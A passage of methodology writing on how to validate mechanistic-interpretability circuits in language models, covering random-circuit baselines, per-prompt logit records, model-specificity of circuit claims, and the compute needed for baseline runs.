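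The random circuits provide a baseline score, which is not always 0. On the multiple-choice questions that Wu and Barez studied, random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2, and so did the model without the circuit they had found. A circuit that scored 0.3 on those questions would be only slightly better than a random one.

The file of per-prompt results should contain both names' logits and the top token, for the model and for the circuit. Other researchers can then recalculate the main score with either kind of average, find the worst prompts, and check whether they share a name or an object.

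The claim should also name the model it covers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with different random seeds. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in every run, but their position in the network varied more. A list of 500 connections is therefore specific to one trained model, even if other models solve the task in the same way.

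All of this takes little compute on GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues' software evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the 20,000 runs for the random circuits could be the largest use of compute. The researcher can reduce them to 5,800 by using 29 random circuits, the smallest number that can show at the 5 per cent level that a candidate circuit beats more than 90 per cent of random ones, provided the candidate beats all 29.
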